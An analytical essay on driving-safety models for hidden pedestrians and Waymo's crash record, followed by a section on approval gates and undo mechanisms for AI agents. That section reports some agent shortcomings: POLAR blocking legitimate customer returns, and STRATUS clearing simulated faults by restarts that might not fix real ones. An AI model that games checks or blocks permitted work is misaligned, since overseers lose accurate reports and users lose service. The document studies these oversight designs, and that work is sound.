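In RSS, pedestrians have priority on a residential street, so a car should be able to stop before it enters the path of any child who might run out. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, from 2018, explains why the company found the resulting speeds unacceptable. A child running at 10 km/h from behind a parked car might come into the camera's view when the car is less than 0.3 metres short of the child's path. A car travelling at 1 m/s needs more than 0.4 metres to stop, so it would have to go slower than 1 m/s even with 5 metres between it and the parked cars.

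The example exaggerates the difficulty. A child 5 metres away needs 1.8 seconds to reach the car's path, and a car 0.3 metres short of the crossing point at 30 km/h would be well past it by then. Mobileye gets such a low speed because it requires the car to stop short of the child's route whenever the child could not stop in time, even if the car would clear the route first. (Mobileye puts the child's stopping distance at about 15 metres, although its stated reaction time and braking give about 5.) Graubohm and colleagues' model checks who would arrive first. With the car and sensor from the earlier 1-metre example, it would allow about 39 km/h at 5 metres from the parked vehicles, even if the child runs at 10 km/h. The very low speeds are a real problem only when the car has to pass close to the parked vehicles.

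Mobileye's alternative was to define when a car is not to blame for hitting a hidden pedestrian. The 2017 paper and the 2018 report both set two conditions. From the moment the pedestrian becomes visible, the car must not accelerate during its reaction time and must then brake until it stops or hits the pedestrian. Its average speed over that period must also be lower than the pedestrian's. Mobileye reasons that at impact, either the car will be much slower than the pedestrian, in which case the pedestrian is to blame by common sense, or both will be moving very slowly, in which case the harm should not be severe.

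The second condition is much more demanding than it looks. The car and the pedestrian are moving for the same length of time, so the one with the lower average speed covers less ground. A pedestrian who starts *x* metres to the side of the car's path has to cover at least *x* metres to reach it. A car that can stop in less than *x* metres will always have covered less ground than that, and so can never be to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the highest constant speed with this guarantee satisfies

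*x* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

This is the clear-distance formula with the sideways distance to the hiding place instead of the visible range. The table gives its results for braking at 6.5 m/s².

| Sideways distance to hiding place | Highest blameless speed, 1 s reaction | Highest blameless speed, 0.4 s reaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m | 3 km/h | 7 km/h |
| 2 m | 6 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 3 m | 9 km/h | 15 km/h |
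| 5 m | 14 km/h | 21 km/h |

Graubohm and colleagues criticise RSS as apparently contradictory on this point. They observe that Mobileye rejects extreme caution around parked cars as too defensive, yet its second condition may require speeds below 10 km/h before any pedestrian appears. The formula supports this criticism, because with a 1-second reaction time, a car at constant speed has to stay below 10 km/h whenever it passes within about 3.4 metres of a hiding place. To drive at 30 km/h, it would need nearly 14 metres of clearance, which few residential streets have. Graubohm and colleagues also object that Mobileye does not disclose the assumptions behind the two conditions or how it assesses the remaining risk.

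A 2018 revision of the RSS paper had already removed the inconsistency by dropping both conditions. Under the revised model, a car may assume that a hidden pedestrian will not step into its path, and it does not have to respond until the pedestrian comes into view. This allows normal speeds past parked cars, but only by classing a child who runs out as an unreasonable event. The German principle of trust does not let drivers make that assumption about children. The revised model's assumptions about hidden road users can vary with the place and with who has priority, so a regulator could restore some protection on residential streets by requiring cars to assume that a hidden pedestrian might be walking towards the road.

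### Who chooses the numbers

Excessive caution can itself cause a collision, so a developer cannot avoid the choice by picking the most cautious figures. D'Amato and colleagues describe a planner that keeps a minimum distance, the "duty of care envelope", from every other road user. The planner is not allowed to avoid one collision by letting someone else into that envelope. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the car could swerve briefly across the centre line, well ahead of an oncoming vehicle. If the developer has assumed that the oncoming driver might suddenly accelerate hard, the envelope will be very large and the planner will rule out the swerve. The car will then brake in its lane and may hit a pedestrian it could have avoided.

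They also think that the RSS following distance is considerably longer than the legal duty of care requires, because its designers wanted to guarantee no collisions. In Florida, for example, a rear driver can rebut the presumption of negligence by showing that the vehicle in front stopped unexpectedly, whereas RSS requires the follower to be ready for sudden braking up to the assumed maximum. RSS can therefore be stricter than the law about the car ahead, even though its 2018 revision is lenient about the child behind the van.

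D'Amato and colleagues would leave developers to translate words such as "reasonable" and "prudent" into numbers, and have courts judge the result by the standard they apply to human drivers. One advantage is that courts have long experience with the question. But they rule after a crash, on the facts of one case. D'Amato and colleagues themselves point out that few traffic violations reach an appeal court, and that a state court's ruling binds only that state. A developer could therefore wait a long time for a ruling on a specific number, such as the walking speed to assume for a hidden child.

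Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would have regulators set the values. Mobileye's report proposes discussions between industry and standards bodies, probably with regulators as facilitators. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022, came out of this kind of work. It covers the assumptions about other road users that are used in safety models for automated driving, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. Developers who follow the standard must consider these assumptions and state them explicitly, but it does not set their values. Two companies could both comply while one assumed that hidden children walk and the other that they run. The standard still helps, because outsiders can challenge an assumption only after someone has written it down.

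The EU went further and set a number in Regulation 2022/1426, under which it approves automated driving systems. The regulation originally required a car to cut its speed by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who crosses from behind an obstruction. Graubohm and colleagues argue that this is physically impossible in some situations. A car travelling at 50 km/h, with a 1-second reaction time and braking at 6.5 m/s², covers about 23 metres while it loses 20 km/h. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead, the car cannot comply unless it had already slowed down. If slowing beforehand counts, the regulation in effect requires cars to approach obstructions more slowly, but it does not specify a speed or where a car should expect a hidden pedestrian.

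The regulation's tests also left the question open. When Graubohm and colleagues reviewed them in 2023, the pedestrians in the collision-avoidance tests moved at 5 km/h, and no test had a child emerging from behind an obstruction. A developer could therefore pass every test without showing how the car chooses its speed beside a row of parked vans.

Of these options, having regulators set values after public consultation seems the best way to deal with hidden pedestrians, because it gives the people at risk some say before anyone is hurt. Courts could still penalise a developer who met the official values but ignored an obvious danger. Expert committees are better suited to questions that depend mostly on measurement, such as how hard cars brake. How fast a hidden child might run can also be measured, but deciding how many such children a car should be able to stop for requires judging how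 much harm is acceptable.

### Blame and safety

Even with agreed numbers, a car that is never to blame may not be safe. Graubohm and colleagues criticize RSS in general for this, saying it focuses on excluding responsibility and does not show that the remaining risk is reasonable.

In an example from the revised RSS paper, a car follows another at a safe distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The follower has no room to swerve and hits the stationary vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not hold the follower responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the leader would keep a safe distance from anything ahead. They are unsure whether the leader can be blamed either, because it drove badly but was not part of the collision. They could have required the follower to allow for a hidden stationary vehicle, which is close to the strict reading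 of the clear-distance rule. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with braking at 10 m/s², the braking distance alone is 45 metres, a gap they reject as incompatible with normal motorway driving.

They reply with a proof that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules. This is a strength of the approach, because a manufacturer can check its own car against the rules without predicting what everyone else will do, and each additional driver or vehicle that complies removes some of the remaining danger. But the proof applies only to road users who follow the rules, so it does not cover debris or a four-year-old who doesn't know them.

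Whether responsibility is a good substitute for safety therefore depends on who bears it. Holding speeding drivers responsible for their collisions gives them a reason to slow down, so a rule that assumes moderate speeds can make that assumption more accurate over time. But a small child who is held responsible will run after the ball just as often, and the rule excuses the only party able to reduce the danger.

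The difference could be large in practice. Ma and colleagues' simulations suggest that driving 20% slower would make many collisions with hidden pedestrians and cyclists avoidable. But under the revised RSS assumption about hidden pedestrians, a car passing parked vans is blameless at either 50 km/h or 40 km/h, so its developer has no reason to choose the lower speed, even though the choice would affect how many children the fleet injured.

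## The view that crash records matter more than a speed rule

A developer would have reason to choose the lower speed if regulators judged its fleet by how many people it injures rather than by who was to blame. On this view, an automated vehicle is acceptable if it causes less harm than human drivers would over the same distance, a condition known as a positive risk balance. The developer can meet this condition in any way that works, such as slowing beside parked vans, braking sooner or never running a red light.

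The main argument for this view is that no single rule captures the whole driving task. A driver who can always stop within the clear distance can still misread a traffic light or turn across someone's path. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the distance its driverless cars have covered. By its count, 404 of these would have been collisions between vehicles at intersections, and only 93 would have involved pedestrians. More than nine-tenths of the injury crashes would therefore still happen under a rule that prevented every collision with a hidden pedestrian.

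A fast reaction may also protect people better than a slow approach. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, and both cars in the comparison brake at 6.5 m/s². A car travelling at 50 km/h that starts braking after 0.4 seconds hits the pedestrian at about 8 km/h. A car travelling at 40 km/h whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react hits at about 32 km/h. A speed rule that ignored reaction time would favour the second car. (The quick-reacting car would do better still at 40 km/h, stopping with 6 metres to spare.)

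Supporters add that waiting for a better car also causes harm. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars only marginally safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

### Crash rates for driverless cars

Outsiders can make the comparison properly only for Waymo, because no national rule requires operators to report their mileage and the other companies publish little or none. The most independent analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. It compares about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways.

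Crash reports for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because companies had to report even trivial contact, while people fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident. They kept the doubtful cases, which counts against Waymo, and were left with 64 of its driverless crashes.

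Waymo's own comparison is larger and more recent, covering 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company takes the human crash rates from police records for the same areas, excluding motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

| Record | Type of crash | Driverless cars, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
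| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | Any that police would normally hear of | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75%) |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | Injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68% to 89%) |
| IIHS, 2021–2024 | Involving a pedestrian | 0.02 | 0.08 | 76% lower (97% lower to 69% higher) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower (79% to 85%) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower (85% to 99%) |
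| Waymo, to June 2026 | Injury to a pedestrian | 0.03 | 0.34 | 93% lower (84% to 97%) |

The intervals in the Waymo rows are approximate. They come from a standard calculation on Waymo's crash counts that treats the human rate as exact and so ignores any error in it. The IIHS pedestrian result rests on a single crash and is consistent with the cars being worse than human drivers. Waymo's larger record is much stronger evidence, with seven pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 93.

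The improvement varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an earlier Waymo comparison, over 56.7 million miles, that also found the largest reduction at intersections. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes. In the IIHS data, another vehicle usually ran into the Waymo car, so limiting the Waymo car's speed would probably do little to reduce these crashes.

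### Which human drivers to compare with

Both analyses use Waymo's own mileage and crash reports, although the company must by law report any crash with an alleged injury and publishes the data for others to check. The choice of human drivers for comparison probably matters more. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure for the urban area is 1.27. Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes explains part of this gap, and its weighting towards busier districts probably explains much of the rest. The estimated reduction in injury crashes is still large, at 90% on Waymo's figures and 76% on those of Teoh and colleagues.

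The allowance for unreported crashes is a national estimate, and the true figure may vary between cities. The allowance raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers by nearly half. Without it, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Some of the difference has nothing to do with driving skill, because about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Empty cars can't be the main explanation, though, because crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. The record also covers only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out.

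The crash record does not yet show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes alone, so it groups deaths with serious injuries. It also uses simulation. When it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its simulated car avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

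Robotaxis may add traffic, so a lower crash rate per mile does not guarantee less harm overall. By Waymo's figures, robotaxis have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human driving they replace. The total number of injury crashes falls as long as more than about 18% of robotaxi miles replace human driving. That seems likely for a taxi service, even one whose cars often drive empty between passengers.

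The more serious problem is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a measure of how people drive, but they add that beating it does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo agrees that its comparison cannot establish whether its cars are safe enough, and says it uses other methods to decide that before release.

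### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The empty car then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north. A nine-year-old girl ran into the road where there was no crossing, and the car struck her. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives these details.

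The girl had come from behind a double-parked SUV. The crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, places the SUV in the opposite lane, to the left of the Waymo car, among other stopped vehicles. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. She walked to the pavement, and Waymo called the emergency services, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) notes that Waymo told the regulator she had minor injuries, while the police reported none.

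Waymo presented the crash as evidence of its cars' value. It calculated that a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph (23 km/h). Waymo says the model behind this figure is peer-reviewed. The model is probably the one the company uses elsewhere to judge collision avoidance, which represents an unimpaired driver already watching the conflict. That is a much higher standard than the average driver in the crash statistics.

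By a rough calculation, if both drivers approached at 17 mph and braked at 6.5 m/s², the human would have started braking about a third of a second after the car did. With the dry-road figure of 8.6 m/s², the difference is about a quarter of a second. On these numbers, reacting slightly sooner cut the impact speed by at least 8 mph, which is good evidence that fast reactions protect people.

However, the comparison covers only what happened once the girl appeared. A driver who had noticed the school and the double-parked cars might already have been driving slower than 17 mph.

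### How much a slower approach would have helped

Braking at 6.5 m/s², the car would take about 3.9 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph and about 4.4 metres to stop from 17 mph. It was therefore at most about half a metre short of stopping in time.

Suppose the car took 0.5 seconds to react. It would have travelled 3.8 metres before braking, and about 7.7 metres in all between detecting the girl and hitting her. The table shows what would have happened over the same distance from other starting speeds.

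| Approach speed | Reaction time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 mph | 0.5 s | Contact at 6 mph |
| 16 mph | 0.5 s | Stops just short |
| 15 mph | 0.5 s | Stops with about 0.9 m to spare |
| 17 mph | 0.8 s (attentive human) | Contact at 14 mph |
| 13 mph | 0.8 s (attentive human) | Stops just short |

The Waymo car would have stopped in time if it had been going 1 mph slower, and the attentive human would have if going about 4 mph slower. The reaction times and the braking rate are assumptions, but the braking rate has little effect on the conclusion for the car. At 8.6 m/s², it would still have stopped in time from about 16 mph.

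The distance is less certain, because a slower car would have met the girl at a different point. If the car had covered the previous 20 metres at 15 mph instead of 17, it would have been more than 2 metres further back when she ran out. That would normally have given it more room, but it would also have changed what its sensors could detect past the SUV. She might have crossed ahead of the car, or seen it and stopped. The calculation illustrates how sensitive the outcome was to speed, but it cannot establish what would have happened.

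A limit that assumed a child was hidden behind the SUV would probably have required a lower speed. With the sensor position and car width from the earlier example, Graubohm and colleagues' model allows 17 mph for a walking child only if the gap between the car and the SUV is at least 2.4 metres. If the child runs at 10 km/h, the gap would have to be about 4.3 metres, which is more than the width of most traffic lanes.

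### The question of appropriate caution

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 28 January. Its opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles and does not mention the human-driver comparison. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of young pedestrians. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were in the area. The investigation also covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, whether they keep to posted speed limits and what the car did after the impact.

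NHTSA appears not to have closed or escalated the investigation by early December 2026. The NTSB published its preliminary findings on 3 March and said they could change. In November, NHTSA opened a separate query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the car was speeding. The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph area, and Santa Monica Daily Press reports in *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* that it happened about 40 feet (12 metres) past a zone boundary. Santa Monica Next argues in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car was probably exceeding a 15 mph school-zone limit moments earlier. The car began braking about 8 metres past the boundary. If the 15 mph limit ended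 at that boundary, the car could have accelerated gently from 15 to 17 mph over those 8 metres, so its speed of 17 mph when braking began does not prove that it broke the lower limit.

NHTSA's question would remain even if the car obeyed every posted limit. Under the American basic speed rule, too, staying within the limit does not excuse a driver who ignores visible signs of danger. A crossing guard and a line of double-parked cars outside a school are very clear warnings.

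### Averages and avoidable harm

A positive risk balance can coexist with harm that the developer could easily have prevented. Suppose slower driving near schools would have prevented two of the seven pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's record. The reduction in these crashes compared with human drivers would have risen from 93% to about 95%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Averages also don't show who bears the risk. In a September 2026 post, Waymo says at least 841 people avoided injuries because its cars drove in place of humans. That is an estimate from crash rates, and nobody can identify those people. Some of the identifiable people its cars did hit might otherwise not have been hurt. A lower total is a good reason to allow the fleet on the road, but it doesn't explain why a car that hit a particular child could not have slowed by another 1 mph.

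Defenders of the crash record can reply that a rule may satisfy the law and still increase deaths. Suppose a strict speed rule cut the fleet's injury crashes by 20% but slowed journeys so much that some passengers went back to human-driven cars. On Waymo's figures, the rule would cause more injuries than it prevented once about 4% of the fleet's miles moved back to human drivers. The threshold would be higher if the passengers switched to sober professional drivers, who presumably crash less than average. Either way, a regulator who checked only whether each car obeyed the rule would miss the injuries caused by passengers switching.

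This is a good argument against very low speeds beside every parked vehicle in a city. It is much weaker against slowing down near schools at drop-off time, because those streets account for a small share of a fleet's miles and the delay would be short. Driving 200 metres at 15 mph instead of 17 takes about 3.5 seconds longer, which is unlikely to send many passengers back to human drivers.

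## The view that an AI agent should act alone only when it can undo the action

Regulators can wait for crash statistics when thousands of cars repeat much the same trips, but a company that gives an agent access to its customer records usually cannot wait for data on the agent's mistakes, because the first serious one may be impossible to repair. One proposal is to treat the ability to reverse an action as the agent's equivalent of braking. The agent may act alone if it could restore what was there before. Otherwise, an approval gate holds the action until a person or a rule allows it.

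Companies already limit agents through permissions, but Waghmare and Sufi point out in *Can You Undo It?* (2026) that an agent can have permission to use a tool whether or not anyone can undo a mistake made with it. The same write permission lets an agent correct one postcode or overwrite the whole postcode column without keeping a copy.

This view is attractive mainly because it requires little foresight. A driver who can stop in time does not need to know whether a fallen tree or a cow is around the bend. Similarly, a designer who cannot list every mistake an agent might make can still check, tool by tool, whether someone could reverse the effects.

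### What counts as undoing

Planning theory, the branch of AI that studies sequences of actions, has a precise definition. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, treat a state as a set of facts, and an action as something that adds some facts and removes others. An action is reversible if some sequence of actions leads back to the original state. It is uniformly reversible if one fixed sequence does this from every state in a chosen set *S*. Writing *a*[*s*] for the state that action *a* produces from state *s*, the sequence π has to satisfy

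π[*a*[*s*]] = *s* for every *s* in *S* where *a* is possible

Suppose an agent sets every customer's newsletter preference to "off". Customers who had it on need it switched back, and those who already had it off need no change. But the two groups now look the same, so no fixed sequence of actions is right for both. Each customer's earlier setting can be restored, but the agent can tell how only if it saved the old values first.

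Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on the choice of *S*. Deleting a record may be reversible if last night's backup contains it and irreversible otherwise, so calling a delete tool "reversible" is a claim about the conditions in which the agent will use it.

Finding a reverse sequence can be hard. Deciding whether one sequence works from every state is NP-complete even when its length is limited, so no known method is fast in all cases. A designer can avoid the search by writing down an inverse for each tool in advance.

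### Earlier work with simulated robots

The idea is older than today's AI agents. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained simulated robots both to do a task and to return to the starting position. Before each action, the part of the system that handled the return estimated its chance of succeeding afterwards. If the estimate was too low, the robot dropped the action and went back. In a small grid world, raising the minimum estimate required from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78%. The contingency planner for cars applies much the same test, accepting a plan only if the car could still stop.

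A yes-or-no test of reversibility can't distinguish breaking one vase from breaking a hundred, since both are irreversible, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. It would also forbid an agent to make an omelette, because that means breaking eggs. They instead subtracted a penalty from the agent's reward, based on how much harder other states are to reach, on average, than if the agent had done nothing. The agent can still make the omelette if the reward for it outweighs the penalty.

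In a simple case, each vase is either intact or broken, and the agent can break vases but not mend them. Each breakage halves the number of arrangements the agent can still reach, so the penalty for breaking *k* vases is 1 − 1/2^*k*. This is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten, and it barely rises between ten and a hundred.

Later researchers estimated reversibility from experience. *Learning to Undo* (2025) uses the order in which states occur. If two states nearly always occur in the same order, the change from the first to the second is probably irreversible. If both orders are about equally common, it is probably reversible. This learning takes many trials, which few companies would allow on live customer records. Designers of software agents have mostly classified actions in advance instead.

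### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes. Actions they call idempotent, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. Reversible actions, such as creating a file that the agent can later delete, have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable at some cost, such as the fee for cancelling a ticket. Irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of some data, have no remedy or only one whose cost is prohibitive.

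Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of the tools available for a task that are idempotent or reversible. An agent that can read, edit and archive records and send emails has a ratio of 3/4 if edits and archiving have exact inverses and emails do not. They argue that a low ratio makes a task harder to correct midway, however capable the model is, because planning cannot unsend an email. They infer that a run of *n* steps will contain, on average, at least (1 − ratio) × *n* actions that are costly or impossible to correct. That follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. The agent in this example could send one email in a hundred steps, or it could send eighty.

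The Revision Absorber algorithm handles a user who changes the instructions while the agent is working. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, using a language model to judge each conflict. Where it can, it reverses or compensates for that action and everything after it. It then plans again from that point, keeping the earlier work.

Zhai and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. The main experiment had 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, and each new instruction contradicted something the agent had already done. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

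| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Completed steps discarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Carry on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Know it from the start (ideal case) | 3.79 | 0 |

The Absorber did about as well as a full restart and discarded far less work, although it used more computation (about 137,000 tokens per run, compared with 117,000 for the restart). The timing of the correction may have helped. In the run that Zhai and colleagues describe in detail, the Absorber kept eight steps and compensated for one, so apparently the agent had not yet built anything on the mistaken action. A later correction would have required discarding more. The experiment also begins when the user intervenes, so it leaves out the detection delay.

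### A score for each action before it happens

The Absorber reacts after the agent has acted. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead looks beforehand for a way to undo the action. For each type of task, a person writes down how each tool's effects could be reversed. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR uses these entries and the current state of the database to assemble a sequence of undo steps, and scores each step.

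| How someone could undo the action | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Another tool reverses it exactly | *w* |
| It is reversible while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool partly makes up for it | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| Nothing can, because it uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| Nothing can, because it reaches someone outside, as an email does | 0 |

Here *w* is the person's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1, and the loss stands for a lasting cost such as a cancellation fee. The whole sequence takes the lowest score in it, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.95, a cancellation with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and goes ahead, but a loss of 0.2 lowers the score to 0.76, so POLAR blocks it.

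Taking the lowest score means one irreversible step blocks the whole sequence, which seems right. But it brings back the problem of the vases, because a hundred cancellations that each score 0.855 get the same score as one. POLAR does add up losses, but only to choose between recovery paths that have already passed.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They used six models, most of them small, and attempted 150 runs for each model in each setting. POLAR raised the average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. In the airline setting, the reward rose from 0.351 to 0.462 for Qwen3-8B, one of the weaker models, but fell from 0.660 to 0.541 for Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest model in that setting. The largest loss was in the shop, where the reward for gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR most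 often blocked returns and exchanges there, which customers can legitimately request.

The scoring probably didn't produce even the airline gains. Kang and colleagues tested a variant of POLAR that kept only the exact-inverse entries. The airline had none, so this variant refused almost every change. Qwen3-8B's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. Blocking nearly every change seems to help a weak agent about as much as working out which changes are reversible. Current leading models are much stronger than the six tested, so refusals might hurt their performance more, although six models are too few to establish a trend.

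The tests were also stricter than the view requires, because POLAR blocked actions instead of asking for approval. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks the user, but they have no reliable results for it.

### Preparing the undo in advance

Other systems let the agent proceed but prepare for failure. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) borrows a 1987 database technique called the saga, which pairs each step of a long job with a compensating action. For example, if an agent books a flight and then a hotel but fails to book a train, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight, paying any fees. It also keeps a log, outside the language model, of what it has booked and on what terms.

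Chang and Geng tried SagaLLM on four scheduling problems in March 2025. They describe the results case by case and give no success rates. In one problem, news of a traffic jam arrives at 1 p.m. The model DeepSeek R1 responded with a plan in which a driver leaves for the airport just after 1, although he had arrived there at 12:40. This mistake is a good argument for an external log. But the problems involved rearranging schedules, with no real bookings to cancel, so they hardly tested compensation.

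*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. Their system repairs faults in cloud services without human help. Before each repair, it records the state of the service and calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service agreements and unhealthy machines. It then runs up to 20 commands while no other agent may change anything, and calculates the score again. If the service is running and the score is no higher, it keeps the changes. Otherwise, it reverses them, latest first, and tries something else. It refuses commands it cannot undo or replaces them with safer ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

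Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of the 13 repair problems in one benchmark. It solved 3 when it could retry but not undo, and 2 when it had only a single attempt. The sample is small, but the difference is large and suggests that the ability to undo makes an agent more useful as well as limiting the damage. In a second benchmark, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems. In eight of the 18, however, it restarted parts of the system, which cleared the simulated fault but might not clear a real one.

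Chen and colleagues also prove that after each completed or reversed repair, severity is no higher than it was at the start. The proof assumes that undoing restores the recorded state exactly. That is a strong assumption, given that agents in *UndoBench* (2026) recovered in only 1,124 of the 2,406 cases where they had completed the task when no fault occurred.

### Cleaning up a customer database

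Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy a database of 10,000 customers. The table shows which steps the agent might take alone under this view. It broadly follows the default policy that Waghmare and Sufi suggest.

| Step | Way back | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find duplicates and badly formatted phone numbers | None needed | Agent |
| Correct the numbers after saving the old ones | Write the old numbers back | Agent, which then notifies a person |
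| Move duplicates to an archive for 30 days | Move them back | Agent, which then notifies a person |
| Empty the archive | None | Person |
| Email customers to confirm their details | A second email | Person |

The agent may correct the numbers alone only if it has a complete record of the old values, can write them back without help, and nobody outside the company has seen or acted on the new ones. If a courier firm receives a fresh copy of the database every night, the edits stop being fully reversible that night.

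The designs classify the email differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. POLAR gives outgoing messages a score of 0, and Waghmare and Sufi also treat sending content to outsiders as irreversible. The right class probably depends on what the email contains. A correction can largely repair a wrong meeting time, but it cannot undo the disclosure of someone else's address to a customer. A company that cannot check each message in advance has good reason to treat all sent emails as irreversible.

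The order of the steps affects how often the agent has to stop for approval. Zhai and colleagues recommend postponing irreversible steps. Here, the agent could finish all the edits before a person reviews them and approves the emails. If it emailed each customer as soon as it had corrected the record, it would need approval thousands of times, or a general approval from someone who had not seen the results.

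The archive also sets a deadline. An undo is useful only if

detection delay + time needed to undo ≤ time for which the undo remains available

The 30-day archive is long enough if a customer complains about a wrongly merged record after three weeks and the repair takes a day, but not if the mistake is first noticed in a quarterly audit. This is the closest the view comes to the clear-distance formula, since the time needed to detect and repair a mistake can be compared directly with the time the archive keeps records. However, the detection delay is hard to know in advance, and a company that underestimates it will find out only after the records it needs have been deleted.

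### What OpenAI asks of its models

An approval gate controls a model from outside, but developers also publish rules for how their models should behave when no gate stops them. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. It also lists controlling side effects as one way to reduce the impact of mistakes. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

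Under these rules, an agent that is unsure whether "tidy the database" includes deleting dormant accounts should ask. But uncertainty about what the user wants and the inability to undo an action are separate reasons to pause. An agent may be confident that the user wants the accounts deleted and be wrong. A rule to ask when unsure works only if the agent recognizes that it is unsure, while a rule requiring approval for permanent deletion applies however confident the agent is.

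### Harm before the undo

The main objection to this view is that a reversible action can do serious harm before anyone reverses it. Suppose an agent mistakes the records of 300 active customers of an online pharmacy for duplicates and archives them at 9 a.m. Someone notices at 11 and restores every record exactly. Those customers still could not order medicine for two hours, and restoring the records does not undo the harm to anyone who missed a dose as a result.

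STRATUS has the same limitation. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a failed repair raises the severity score from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the system restores it to 15. Their proof leaves out these intermediate values because other agents do not see them. But customers would notice the disruption, since the repair begins by shutting down every running copy of the service.

Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge the objection but reply that reversibility is one test among several and does not replace limits based on severity or authorisation. By their reasoning, the agent should also have assessed how much harm a wrong archiving could do before someone noticed, and checked whether the company had authorised it to close active accounts.

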